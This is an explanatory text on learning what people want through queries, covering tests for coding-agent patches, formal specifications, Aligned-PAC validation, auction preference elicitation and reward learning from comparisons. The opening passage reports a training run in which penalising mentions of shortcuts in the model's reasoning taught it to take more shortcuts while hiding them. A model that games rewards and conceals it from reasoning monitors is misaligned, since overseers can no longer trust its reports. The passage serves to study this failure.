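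A penalty for taking shortcuts can teach a model to hide them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any product, in which such a penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

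If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often. A judge who relies on the written reasoning rewards a model for following the rule "take no shortcuts", but also for following the rule "write about no shortcuts".

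Cheating may be getting rarer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, any count of cheating includes only the kinds that investigators can recognize.

### Adding the right tests

The choice of tests matters more than their number. A single numeric password exposed the mistake in the Django patches, which a thousand random text passwords would have missed. Measuring which lines of code the tests run doesn't show whether the tests are well chosen, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result it affects.

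The second stage of SWE-ABS chooses tests by looking for disagreement between patches. It starts with a wrong patch that passes every existing test and creates a test that this patch fails and the developers' patch passes, so each new test eliminates at least one wrong patch. Jha and colleagues' tool found its distinguishing inputs in much the same way.

The result can be only as good as the list of rivals. The synthesis tool's solver could search every program its library could build, so when it found no second program, the library could not build one. When a language model stops producing new wrong patches, others may still exist.

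If the agent sees a test and revises its program to pass it, that test can no longer provide independent evidence that the program is right. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which checks influenced the choice of a patch and keeping others for the final assessment. Extra tests also take resources to run. In some of the studies they audited, more testing within a fixed budget left the tools with fewer correct repairs.

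### Asking the user about one test

SWE-ABS can compare rival patches with the developers' solution. In ordinary work no such solution exists yet, so a test on which two programs give different results doesn't show which one is right. If the agent supplies the expected output, the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the program, and the program will pass.

In the Django example, the agent could settle the question by asking the user, "If someone enters the password as the number 1234, should the program convert it to text?" This is a membership query, and the user can answer it without reading code. A "yes" rules out every patch that lacks the conversion.

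An agent can save its user most of the work by first grouping the candidates by behavior. Suppose it writes 20 patches, runs them all on many inputs, and finds that they fall into four groups, with every patch in a group producing the same outputs. Two answers may then be enough to choose a group, as with the four expense rules. Inputs on which all 20 patches agree don't help distinguish the groups.

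But a mistake shared by all the patches would also be on inputs where they agree. If all 20 patches ignore numeric passwords, the agent will never ask about them. It could add a few questions about unusual inputs on which the patches agree, just as random boxes could reveal a chocolate query outside the restricted language. The user also has to know the answer. Somebody who has never considered numeric passwords may approve whatever output the agent suggests, and the suite will then contain a wrong test that everyone trusts.

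Approved tests have a practical advantage over other feedback because the agent can rerun them after each later change. A single answer from the user therefore keeps ruling out wrong programs.

### Proving the program correct

A formal proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. The programmer writes a specification in a logical language, and a proof checker verifies each step of a proof that the program always meets that specification. An agent can then search for proofs without restriction, because a sound checker will not accept an invalid one.

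*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats mathematics as an exception, where the measured goal and the real goal can be the same. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a valid proof is what the person wants. But someone who asks for a program wants it to do what they have in mind, and the specification is one more attempt to write that down.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the numbers in the output must never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The checker reliably answers an equivalence query about the specification, but only the user can answer one about the intended rule. Sorting needs only two short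 conditions, which anyone can review, but the specification for a payroll system may be so long that reviewing it is about as hard as reviewing the program.

### Holding back requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a framework for situations where nobody can write a complete specification but people can state many partial ones. They call it Aligned-PAC learning because it extends PAC identification from a sample of cases to a sample of requirements.

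A requirement (they call it a "proxy") has three parts:

- a loss function ℓ, which scores the program's behavior on one case from 0 for good to 1 for bad
- a distribution D, which supplies the cases that matter for this requirement
- a threshold τ, which is the highest average loss that is still acceptable.

The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, which stands for everything the person cares about. The aim is to find a program or model h for which

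Pr[average loss of h on cases from D > τ]

is as small as possible, where the probability is over requirements drawn from T. It is the share of requirements that h violates.

Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose one driving situation in 1,000 is a sudden hazard. Model A handles 1% of routine situations and 50% of hazards badly. Model B handles 1.2% of routine situations and 1% of hazards badly. A has the lower overall error rate, at 1.05% against 1.20%, although it is far more dangerous. If routine driving and hazards are separate requirements, each with a threshold of 2%, B meets both, while A fails the second and can't make up for it with better routine driving.

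Under ordinary PAC identification, a rule that decided every claim above $5,000 wrongly could still be accepted, because such claims were rare. Here a company can address this by setting a separate requirement for large claims.

To check a finished program, the developers sample requirements that played no part in building it. They test each one on a fresh sample of its own cases, and accept the program only if its average loss stays within the threshold every time. The validation theorem says how many they need. Call a violation serious if the true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of seriously violated requirements, and δ the acceptable risk of approving a program that exceeds it. Then it is enough to sample

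n = ⌈2 · ln(1/δ) / ε⌉ requirements, with k = ⌈ln 2 / (2γ²)⌉ cases for each.

With ε and δ both at 5% and γ at 0.1, the developers need 120 requirements and 35 cases for each, or 4,200 cases in all.

1. If the program seriously violates a requirement, 35 cases expose this with a probability of at least one half, by the same inequality that gave the number of repeated questions for a noisy labeler.
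2. If the program seriously violates more than 5% of requirements, each sampled requirement therefore has a chance of more than 2.5% of exposing it.
3. The chance that it passes all 120 is then less than 0.975^120, or about 4.8%.

For software, the threshold will often be zero, because the program must never fail. Then 7 cases for each requirement are enough for the first step, since a program that fails on more than 10% of cases passes all 7 with a probability below 0.9^7, or about 48%. The total drops from 4,200 cases to 840. But a program that passes may still fail on 9% of the cases for every requirement, which is within the 10% margin.

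When the threshold is above zero, the check can be far too strict. Suppose the threshold is 10% for every requirement and a program fails on only 5% of the cases for each. It passes each sample of 35 cases about 90% of the time, so its chance of passing all 120 samples is about six in a million. The theorem limits the risk of accepting a bad program but doesn't guarantee that a good one will pass. Larger samples for each requirement reduce this problem.

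The developers also have to choose the program before they draw the requirements. If it fails and they repair it, they need to draw new requirements for the next check, because the repaired program depends on the old ones. If they reused the same 120 until the program passed them all, they would be treating them as an ordinary visible test suite.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly increases the weight of the requirements a model handles worst. If the learner can always find a good model for any given weighting, the method produces a random mixture of models that meets every training requirement on average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before its success extends to new ones, so the separate check matters.

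### Where the requirements come from

The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the requirements. Suppose a company lists 1,000 requirements for its expense software and holds back 120 of them at random. If the software passes those 120, the company learns something about the other items on the list, but nothing about requirements that nobody wrote down, since these had no chance of being drawn. If every requirement about passwords assumes that a password is text, a check of any size will miss the Django mistake.

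If 900 of the 1,000 requirements are near-duplicates about the spending limit, a program can violate all 40 requirements about fraud and still be within the permitted 5%. Each concern counts in proportion to its share of the list, so the company has to choose those shares deliberately.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements from a description of what the person wants, but note that the agent might share blind spots with the model it is checking. The agent could find more missing requirements by studying how candidate programs fail. But its requirements would then depend on the programs, and the theorem applies only when the distribution of requirements is fixed in advance.

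## A bidder's preferences over bundles

A coding agent has to get the whole program right, but somebody who asks about preferences often needs only enough answers to make one decision. Auctions are a well-studied case. In a combinatorial auction, an auctioneer sells several items at once and bidders say what they would pay for sets of items, called bundles. Bidding on bundles matters when items affect each other's value. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and somebody who needs one pair will pay little extra for a second.

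The auctioneer in this section wants to divide the items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible. With 20 items there are 1,048,575 bundles, too many for a bidder to price individually. Asking bidders about bundles in rounds is also slow. Canada's 2014 radio spectrum auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026).

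The auctioneer's two main questions resemble membership and equivalence queries. In a value query, the auctioneer asks what one bundle is worth to the bidder. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, identify this with a membership query, although the answer is an amount of money rather than yes or no. In a demand query, the auctioneer asks whether a certain bundle is the one the bidder wants at given prices. If it isn't, the bidder names one she would prefer, much as a "no" to an equivalence query comes with a counterexample.

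### Finding a value with yes/no questions

The auctioneer can also ask, "Would you pay $50 for this bundle?" Each offer is then a bundle and a price, and the bidder's intended rule labels it "yes" if the bundle is worth at least that price to her. For any one bundle, the rule is a spending limit, which binary search finds to the cent in 20 questions over the same range as before.

Suppose a bidder wants one particular set of items out of 20 and has no use for anything less. The auctioneer first finds what all 20 items together are worth to her, which takes 20 questions. It then tries removing each item, as the assistant did with the conditions on a claim, and asks whether she would still pay that amount for the rest. After 20 more questions, only the set she wants is left. There are nearly 2^40 combinations of a set and a value, so by the counting bound no method can guarantee an answer in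 fewer than 40 questions.

A bidder can throw away items she doesn't want, so an extra item never makes a bundle worth less to her. Her preferences are therefore monotone, like the approval rules, which makes the full collection a safe starting point.

Monotone preferences can still be extremely complicated. Suppose there are 20 items for sale, and a bidder would pay $1 for any bundle of 11 or more and nothing for any bundle of nine or fewer. There are 184,756 bundles of exactly ten items. None of them contains another, so her preferences are monotone whichever of them she wants. The auctioneer learns nothing about the other ten-item bundles from her answer about one, and so needs 184,756 yes/no questions to learn what she wants.

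### Stopping when the decision is settled

The auctioneer may not need to learn all this. Blum and colleagues give the example of a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 for any bundle with an item missing. The only other bidder would pay at most $50 for everything. If the auctioneer splits the items, each bidder's share is worth at most $50 to them, so no split is worth more than the $100 from giving the collector the whole set.

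With 20 items, 22 yes/no questions settle this. The auctioneer asks the collector whether she would pay $100 for everything, then whether she would pay more than $50 for each of the 20 bundles missing exactly one item. Finally, the auctioneer asks the other bidder whether they would pay more than $50 for everything. The auctioneer doesn't learn what the smaller bundles are worth, but no answer about them could change the decision.

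The saving can be large even when both bidders' preferences are easy to describe. Suppose each of two bidders has a minimum number of items and will pay $1 for any bundle that meets it, except for one bundle of exactly the minimum size. If the first bidder's minimum is ten, finding her exception can take 184,755 questions. Blum and colleagues show how to find the best division of the items between the two bidders with at most nine questions.

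1. The auctioneer finds the first bidder's number by binary search, with one extra question in case the search happened to hit her exception. This takes six questions.
2. It finds two bundles of that size that she accepts, which takes two more.
3. It asks the second bidder about the items left over from the first of these bundles. If he accepts them, both bidders are satisfied.
4. If he refuses, the auctioneer gives the first bidder the other bundle. Either the leftovers in step 3 were the second bidder's exception, and he will accept the new ones, or no division can satisfy both.

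A demand query can reduce the number of questions even further. Suppose the first bidder values each item separately, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its items, while the second has arbitrary preferences. The auctioneer asks the first bidder for her 20 values, then asks the second which bundle he would buy if those values were the prices. The second bidder picks the bundle whose value to him exceeds its price by the most. Since the price equals what the first bidder loses, his choice also maximizes the total value. The auctioneer needs only 21 questions because the second bidder compares the million or so bundles himself.

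*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to groups. It uses accept/reject questions to look for a lottery over several options that everyone will accept, without fully learning anyone's preferences.

### When the decision depends on a hidden bundle

Stopping early doesn't always help. Blum and colleagues arrange the items in a square grid, say with 20 rows and 20 columns. One bidder wants any complete row and the other wants any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer cannot satisfy both. A coin toss then labels each of the 400 items heads or tails. The row bidder will also accept the set of all the items labeled heads, and the column bidder will also accept the set of all those labeled tails. The way to satisfy both is now to give them these two sets.

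Even an auctioneer that knows everything except how the coins fell needs more than 524,000 value queries on average. A useful question to the row bidder must leave out at least one item from every row, and she says "yes" only if all the missing items are tails, which has a probability of at most one in 2^20. With prices for single items, the auctioneer still needs about 25,000 questions on average, because the set of heads contains about 200 items and so is very unlikely to be cheaper than the cheapest row.

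Blum and colleagues point out that preferences like these are easy to learn approximately. But a learner that missed the set of heads, as random tests missed the director's special group, would be wrong about the one bundle that the best division depends on.

### Turning a learning algorithm into an auction

*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) proved that any method that learns from membership and equivalence queries can be turned into one that finds the best division. If the original method needs only a polynomial number of queries, so does the new one. The paper's demand queries allow a separate price for every bundle and different prices for different bidders.

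1. The auctioneer runs a learning algorithm for each bidder until it needs an equivalence query. The algorithm now has a guess about what every bundle is worth to that bidder.
2. The auctioneer calculates the best division according to the guesses. It also calculates prices at which, if the guesses are right, no bidder would prefer another bundle and no other division would bring in more money. Such prices always exist.
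3. It offers each bidder their share at these prices.
4. If everyone says "yes", the auctioneer has found the best division. If a bidder names a better bundle, the auctioneer asks what both bundles are worth to her. The guess must be wrong about at least one of them, and that bundle is the counterexample her learning algorithm needs.

The guess in step 4 must be wrong because it implies that, at these prices, the offered bundle is at least as good for her as the other one, and she has just said that the other one is better.

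To see why a unanimous "yes" is enough, write v for a bidder's true value for their share and p for its price. The total value of a division is

sum of v = sum of (v − p) + sum of p

The bidders' answers show that no other division would make the first sum on the right larger. The auctioneer chose the prices so that no other division would make the second sum larger. The total is therefore as high as possible, even if the guesses about other bundles are wrong.

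The prices can affect how early the procedure stops. Suppose Anna would pay $120 for a printer with ink and nothing for either alone. Ben would pay $80 for a desk, $60 for the printer, or $80 for both. The auctioneer knows about Anna's $120 and Ben's $80 for the desk, but guesses that the printer alone is worth nothing to Ben. It proposes to give Anna the printer and ink, and Ben the desk.

| Prices for Ben | His gain from the desk | His gain from the printer | His answer |
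|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the guess: desk $80, printer free | $0 | $60 | No, the printer |
| Everything free | $80 | $60 | Yes |

Both price lists meet the conditions in step 2, and Anna's items are also free in the second. The auctioneer arrives at the same division with either list, but it learns about Ben's $60 only with the first. Lahaie and Parkes conjecture that lower prices generally reveal less about the bidders. These prices are only part of a question, and what the bidders finally pay can differ from them.

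The theorem applies to a bidder who wants any one of several bundles, each with its own value. Lahaie and Parkes adapt Angluin's algorithm for approval rules to such preferences, with the same limits on the number of queries. For five bundles chosen from 20 items, the limits are six equivalence queries and 100 membership queries.

This result differs from the one about the grid, where the bidders also want one of a short list of bundles, because the auctioneer can now set prices for whole bundles. It can charge the row bidder $1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and make all other bundles free. If the heads don't include a complete row, she will choose a free bundle that contains all of them, and the auctioneer can then remove the extra items one at a time. But she has to notice that bundle among an enormous number of others, and equivalence queries are hard for people to answer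 for the same reason.

The theorem also assumes that bidders answer truthfully and care only about what they receive and what they pay. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of items, the number of bidders and the length of the description of their preferences. For the bidder with arbitrary preferences over ten-item bundles, this description may list many thousands of bundles.

### How much the bidders must reveal

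No other type of question can remove this last difficulty. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best division must also reveal prices that support it, like those in step 2. For two bidders with arbitrary monotone preferences over 20 items, describing those prices can require as many numbers as there are bundles.

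Accepting a good division instead of the best one doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. To guarantee more than half of the highest possible total value, the two bidders must send at least 184,756 bits in the worst case. The proof uses the preferences over ten-item bundles described above. Each preference of the first bidder has a mirror preference for the second, who will pay $1 for a bundle exactly when the first would pay nothing for the remaining items. When the two bidders have mirror preferences, every division is worth exactly $1.

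1. Suppose two different preferences, v and w, each lead to the same conversation when paired with their own mirrors, and so to the same division.
2. If v is instead paired with the mirror of w, the conversation is still the same, because each bidder's messages depend only on their own preferences and on what has been said so far. The same goes for w and the mirror of v.
3. The preferences v and w disagree about some bundle. Say v wants it and w does not. Then v and the mirror of w can both be satisfied, for a total of $2. To get more than half of that, the division must satisfy both.
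4. That division then satisfies neither w nor the mirror of v, although this pair could have had $1.

Each preference therefore requires a different conversation, and there are at least 2^184,756 preferences. But the auctioneer can guarantee half of the best total with two value queries, by selling all the items as one bundle to the bidder who values it more.

This is a worst case over arbitrary preferences, and restrictions can make the problem much easier. Suppose the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of the others. Then a single price per item is enough, and the auctioneer can find these prices with a polynomial amount of communication. Under the weaker condition that each extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has, finding the best division can still require an exponential amount of communication. But the auctioneer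 can guarantee half of the best total value by giving out the items one at a time, each to the bidder to whom it adds the most value. With ten bidders and 20 items, the bidders report 200 values in this process. Selling everything as one bundle guarantees only a tenth of the best total.

### Asking fewer questions with machine learning

Real bidders' preferences have patterns, and recent auction designs use machine learning to exploit them. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) train a neural network for each bidder to predict how much that bidder values every bundle. Their auction starts with 40 demand queries, using prices for single items. It sets some of these prices at levels where the networks predict that demand will match supply, and it stops if demand does match. Otherwise, it follows with up to 60 value queries. Most of these ask each bidder about the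 bundle they would get if the items were divided in the way the networks predict is best.

Asking demand queries first matters because they quickly direct the networks toward bundles that bidders care about, whereas early value queries would be about random bundles. But Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions, even unlimited demand queries with item prices cannot guarantee much more than half of the best total value.

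In simulations of Canada's 2014 auction, a new design that combines value and demand queries lost 4.8% of the highest possible total value after 100 queries. The best earlier design with only value queries lost 7.8%, and the best with only demand queries lost 6.9%. The new design beat the first of these final results after 54 queries and the second after 74. The simulated bidders always answered correctly.

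Paul Tosta and colleagues study how to choose prices when each question should also help with the next one. In their simplest example, two bidders want the same item. Their values are $2 and $1 with probability 25%, $4 and $3 with probability 35%, or $6 and $5 with probability 40%. The auction ends at a price that only one of them will pay.

A price between $5 and $6 is the most likely to end the auction immediately. If it fails, neither bidder wants the item in either of the two remaining cases, so the auctioneer cannot tell which case is true. Starting with this price takes 1.85 rounds on average. A price between $3 and $4 succeeds less often, but if it fails, the auctioneer can tell which case is true from whether both bidders want the item or neither does. Starting with this price takes 1.65 rounds on average. In a similar example with 1,000 possibilities, always choosing the price most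 likely to succeed takes 334 rounds on average, while repeatedly halving the possibilities takes at most ten.

Paul Tosta and colleagues trained a neural network on whole auctions, and it learned the better opening in all five runs. But in larger simulations with ten bidders and 12 items, it needed more rounds than an older method in three of four types of auction. Its main advantage there was computing time, since the older method used 300 to 900 times as much to choose prices.

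Language models can ask bidders questions in ordinary words. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a software representative that dealt with the auctioneer. They simulated auctions of six items, such as jams or electric scooters, with 27 bidders in groups of three. The table shows how many times a representative had to consult its bidder before the division of the items reached 75% of the highest possible total value.

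| Representative | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithm from Lahaie and Parkes | 10 |
| Language model that also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| The same, after one open question about the bidder's preferences | 2 |

The answer to an open question can give far more information than a "yes" or "no", and the language model can use general knowledge, such as that a tablet and its pencil go together. The advantage disappeared when the goal was to learn a bidder's exact values. A method that started with the language model and then switched to the learning algorithm needed about ten more consultations than the algorithm alone.

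The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the representatives and the bidders, which may have made the bidders' preferences unusually easy to guess. Huang and colleagues suggest experiments with people as a next step. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), which proposes similar representatives for assigning students to courses, also calls careful testing essential before anyone adopts them.

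### Bidders who gain by lying

A bidder may also have a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If the collector has to pay whatever she says the set is worth, she will say less than $100, and if she pays nothing, she will exaggerate. Questioning her cannot expose a lie she keeps up consistently, just as it cannot expose a persistent error.

The usual remedy is to remove the reason to lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. If the other bidder would pay $42 for the complete set, he would have won it had the collector not bid, so she pays $42. Her own answers affect whether she wins but not this price. If she understates her value, she gains nothing and may lose the set.

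These payments require extra questions because the auctioneer also has to find the best division with each bidder left out in turn. After the first 22 questions, the auctioneer knew only that the other bidder's value was at most $50. Finding the exact amount takes up to 13 more yes/no questions.

The guarantee that truth is a bidder's best strategy holds only if the others also answer truthfully. Blum and colleagues imagine a bidder who drops out after hearing a certain series of questions. A rival could then profit by giving false answers that lead the auctioneer to ask those questions. Blum and colleagues also warn that the argument fails if the auctioneer finds only an approximately best division, as the machine learning designs usually do. Soumalias and colleagues say that a bidder could sometimes gain by answering their value queries falsely, but argue that the incentives to be truthful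 are strong in practice.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) analyzes VCG payments when the auctioneer estimates values from comparisons between two options. The error in these estimates then limits how much a bidder can gain by lying. The bound on this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions per person, so halving the bound takes about four times as many questions.

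### Bidders who do not know their own values

An honest bidder may also be unable to answer. A phone company may need a business plan to value a bundle of licenses, and it is unlikely to have such a plan for a random bundle.

Yes/no questions at chosen prices can require less analysis from the company. Suppose it knows only that a bundle is worth between $30 million and $50 million. It can say "yes" at $25 million and "no" at $60 million, but at $40 million it can only say "I don't know". If the only rival for the bundle would pay $20 million, the auctioneer doesn't need an answer at $40 million to decide who should get it. If the rival would pay $40 million, the company has to do the analysis, and it now knows which bundle to analyze.

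*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) shows how to adapt its questions so that bidders can report bounds instead of exact values, but leaves a complete auction that uses bounds to future work. Bounds help only if they are accurate, and if the company's forecast of customer demand is too optimistic, its answers at every price may reflect that mistake. VCG payments will not fix it, because the company believes it is telling the truth.

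## A reward function learned from comparisons

People often can't put a price on what they want, as bidders in an auction must, but can still say which of two options they like better. A reward function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options, and an agent can try to learn it by asking, "Is A better than B?" Each question is a membership query about a pair, and the answer under the intended rule is "yes" if A has the higher reward.

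Developers of robots and language models often use this question. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) attribute its popularity largely to how easily people can answer it, even though each answer provides at most one bit of information.

### How an answer cuts the space of weights

Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, and its owner wants the cup to stay away from both. The robot assumes that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of two features:

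R = w₁ · (distance from the laptop) + w₂ · (distance from the person)

It doesn't know the weights. For any number of features, write w for the list of weights and φ(A) for the list of route A's feature values. The answer "A is better" then means that

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

where the first dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding up the results.

With two features, each possible w is an arrow on a sheet of paper, with w₁ measured across and w₂ upward. Each comparison corresponds to a straight line through the arrow's starting point, and the answer shows which side the arrow is on. After several answers, the version space is a wedge. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe the general case, where each answer confines the weights to one half of the space.

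Doubling both weights changes no answer, so only the arrow's direction matters. If both weights are positive, the direction is between 0 degrees, where only the laptop matters, and 90 degrees, where only the person does. To cut this range at an angle m, the robot offers the owner a choice between a route that stays 10 cm farther from the person and one that stays 10 · tan(m) cm farther from the laptop. She chooses the route farther from the person exactly when her angle is above m.

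Suppose her angle is 30 degrees, so she values 10 cm of distance from the person as much as 5.8 cm of distance from the laptop. The table shows a binary search.

| Question | Extra distance from the laptop, against 10 cm from the person | Her choice | Remaining angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cm | laptop | 0° to 45° |
| 2 | 4.1 cm | person | 22.5° to 45° |
| 3 | 6.7 cm | laptop | 22.5° to 33.8° |
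| 4 | 5.3 cm | person | 28.1° to 33.8° |
| 5 | 6.0 cm | laptop | 28.1° to 30.9° |
| 6 | 5.7 cm | person | 29.5° to 30.9° |
| 7 | 5.8 cm | laptop | 29.5° to 30.2° |

Seven questions leave a range of 0.7 degrees. Six could not guarantee a range of one degree or less, by the counting bound. If the robot cut the range at random angles, it would need about 180 questions before the remaining range averaged one degree.

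### More features and unreliable answers

With k features that the owner is known to value, the robot can compare one of them with each of the others. This takes 7(k − 1) questions, or 63 for ten features. The number of questions grows linearly with the number of features, while one more question per trade-off doubles the precision. The method works only if the robot can produce routes that differ in just two features and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the owner stops caring about the laptop once the cup is a meter away, her intended rule is outside the class of weighted sums.

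Noise is a greater problem, because binary search leads to pairs that are nearly tied. Most of this research uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where a larger β means more reliable answers. Measure distances in units of 10 cm, take weights of 0.87 and 0.5, which correspond to 30 degrees, and let β be 10. The owner then answers the first question correctly 97% of the time and the seventh only 51% of the time. By the earlier formula for repeated questions, the robot would have to ask the seventh question about 16,000 times to reduce the risk of error to 1%. If it could show routes that differ by ten times as much, 1 m against 58 cm, she would be right 62% of the time and 171 repeats would be enough.

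Real people may not become more reliable as the differences between items grow. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out that answers are ambiguous both when two items are nearly identical and when they have nothing in common, and propose a model of people's answers that allows for both. Repeating questions cannot correct for an owner's consistent misjudgment of distances, because that is a persistent error.

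### Choosing the next comparison

With many features and noisy answers, the robot can no longer simply halve a range. Many active methods instead keep a probability for each possible w and choose the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if w were known)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The subtraction removes uncertainty that comes only from the person's noise. If the two routes are identical, each answer has a 50% chance whatever the weights are, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible weights give A a 95% chance and the other half give B a 95% chance, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

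Zhou and Biyik applied this rule to neural networks, which can represent rewards that are not weighted sums. To keep the calculation manageable, they tracked uncertainty about only 200 numbers that summarize the network. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives, and ran about five times as fast as training several networks side by side. Of the three rules they tried for choosing questions, information gain was the only one that never did worse than random questions with any of the five methods. The answers in these tests came from a program with a single reward function. When the answers came from many different people, none of the methods predicted preferences well.

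A bad rule for choosing questions can waste nearly all of them. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analyze an existing method that trains a language model while collecting comparisons. Their example has three replies, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The method's estimates of how the two bad replies compare with the good one are uncertain, so it explores the bad ones. But it compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about the good one. There is at least a 16% chance that the model stays at least half a point below the best achievable score for e^(r/c)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the method allows for and c is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. If r/c is 20, this is more than 240 million rounds. Li and Yan avoid this problem by comparing a reply from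 the current model with one from the previous version.

The robot also may not need precise weights. Suppose every angle between 25 and 35 degrees leads to the same best route. The search in the table could then stop after four questions. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses this idea in medicine. Its method has clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, and chooses each pair for what the answer should reveal about a treatment's effect rather than about the weights.

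### Better and good enough

A comparison doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. Suppose the owner ranks three routes A, B and C, from best to worst. She may accept none of them, only A, only A and B, or all three. Similarly, adding the same constant to the reward of every possible reply to a prompt doesn't change how those replies compare with each other.

If the owner judges routes one at a time, approving A and B and refusing C, the robot learns that it may take A or B, but not which is better. Once the robot has a ranking, it can use binary search to find where the acceptable routes end, which takes ten approval questions for 1,000 routes. But if it knows nothing about the reward in advance, ranking 1,000 routes takes at least 8,530 comparisons, while asking about each route separately takes only 1,000 questions.

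*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines yes/no judgments with comparisons. It cites evidence that people make fewer mistakes when they compare options than when they judge them one at a time. The method assumes that a person never prefers an unacceptable option to an acceptable one, so if she prefers A to B, the learner can discard every rule that accepts B and rejects A.

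There are four ways to label A and B as acceptable or not. A comparison eliminates one of them, while a membership query about A eliminates two. If all four are equally likely, the comparison gives 0.42 bits and the membership query one bit, so about 2.4 comparisons should replace one membership query.

Shah and colleagues' results are close to this rough estimate. In one experiment, a simulated teacher used the rule that a robot on colored tiles must dry off after touching water and before recharging. As the researchers raised the penalty for membership queries, the learner asked for roughly two more comparisons for each membership query it avoided. In another experiment, with rules made of two thresholds, the ratio was 2.4.

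They also tested seven small benchmark automata. The table shows four of them, with each membership query counted as eight comparisons. The counts leave out equivalence queries, which both methods needed in equal numbers.

| Automaton | Membership queries when used alone | Queries when combined | Cost alone | Cost combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 membership, 15.9 comparisons | 58 | 38 |
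| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 membership, 84.3 comparisons | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 membership, 9.1 comparisons | 91 | 43 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 membership, 78.7 comparisons | 150 | 176 |

The combination took less effort for five of the seven automata and more for numbers 4 and 7. Shah and colleagues designed the simulated preferences to be informative, so the reduction might be smaller with people.

Comparisons can reveal errors by contradicting each other. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong, and the learner can discard some of these answers or ask again.

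### Different rewards, same answers

Even unlimited comparisons leave several reward functions in the version space. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no ranking. Nor does potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyzed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives every place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

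to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value.

Suppose γ is 1, the kitchen has potential 5, and the hall and the office have potential 0. The robot gains 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 5 whenever it leaves. Every route from the hall to the office keeps its original total, so comparing these routes can't reveal the change, and the best route stays the same. If the robot gained 5 points for entering but lost nothing for leaving, it could collect points by going in and out. Ng and colleagues prove that shaping and rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behavior in every environment.

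*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of feedback leave undetermined about a reward function. It finds that perfectly reliable comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones. Suppose the owner likes hot coffee best, then cold coffee, then spilled coffee. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 would give the same ranking as rewards of 10, 4 and 0. But a fast route that delivers hot coffee half the time and spills it half the time is worth 5 on average. She would prefer guaranteed cold coffee to that route if cold coffee is worth 6, but not if it is worth 4.

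If her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the size of the gap between two results from how often she prefers one to the other. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. It is safer to ask her about the gamble itself.

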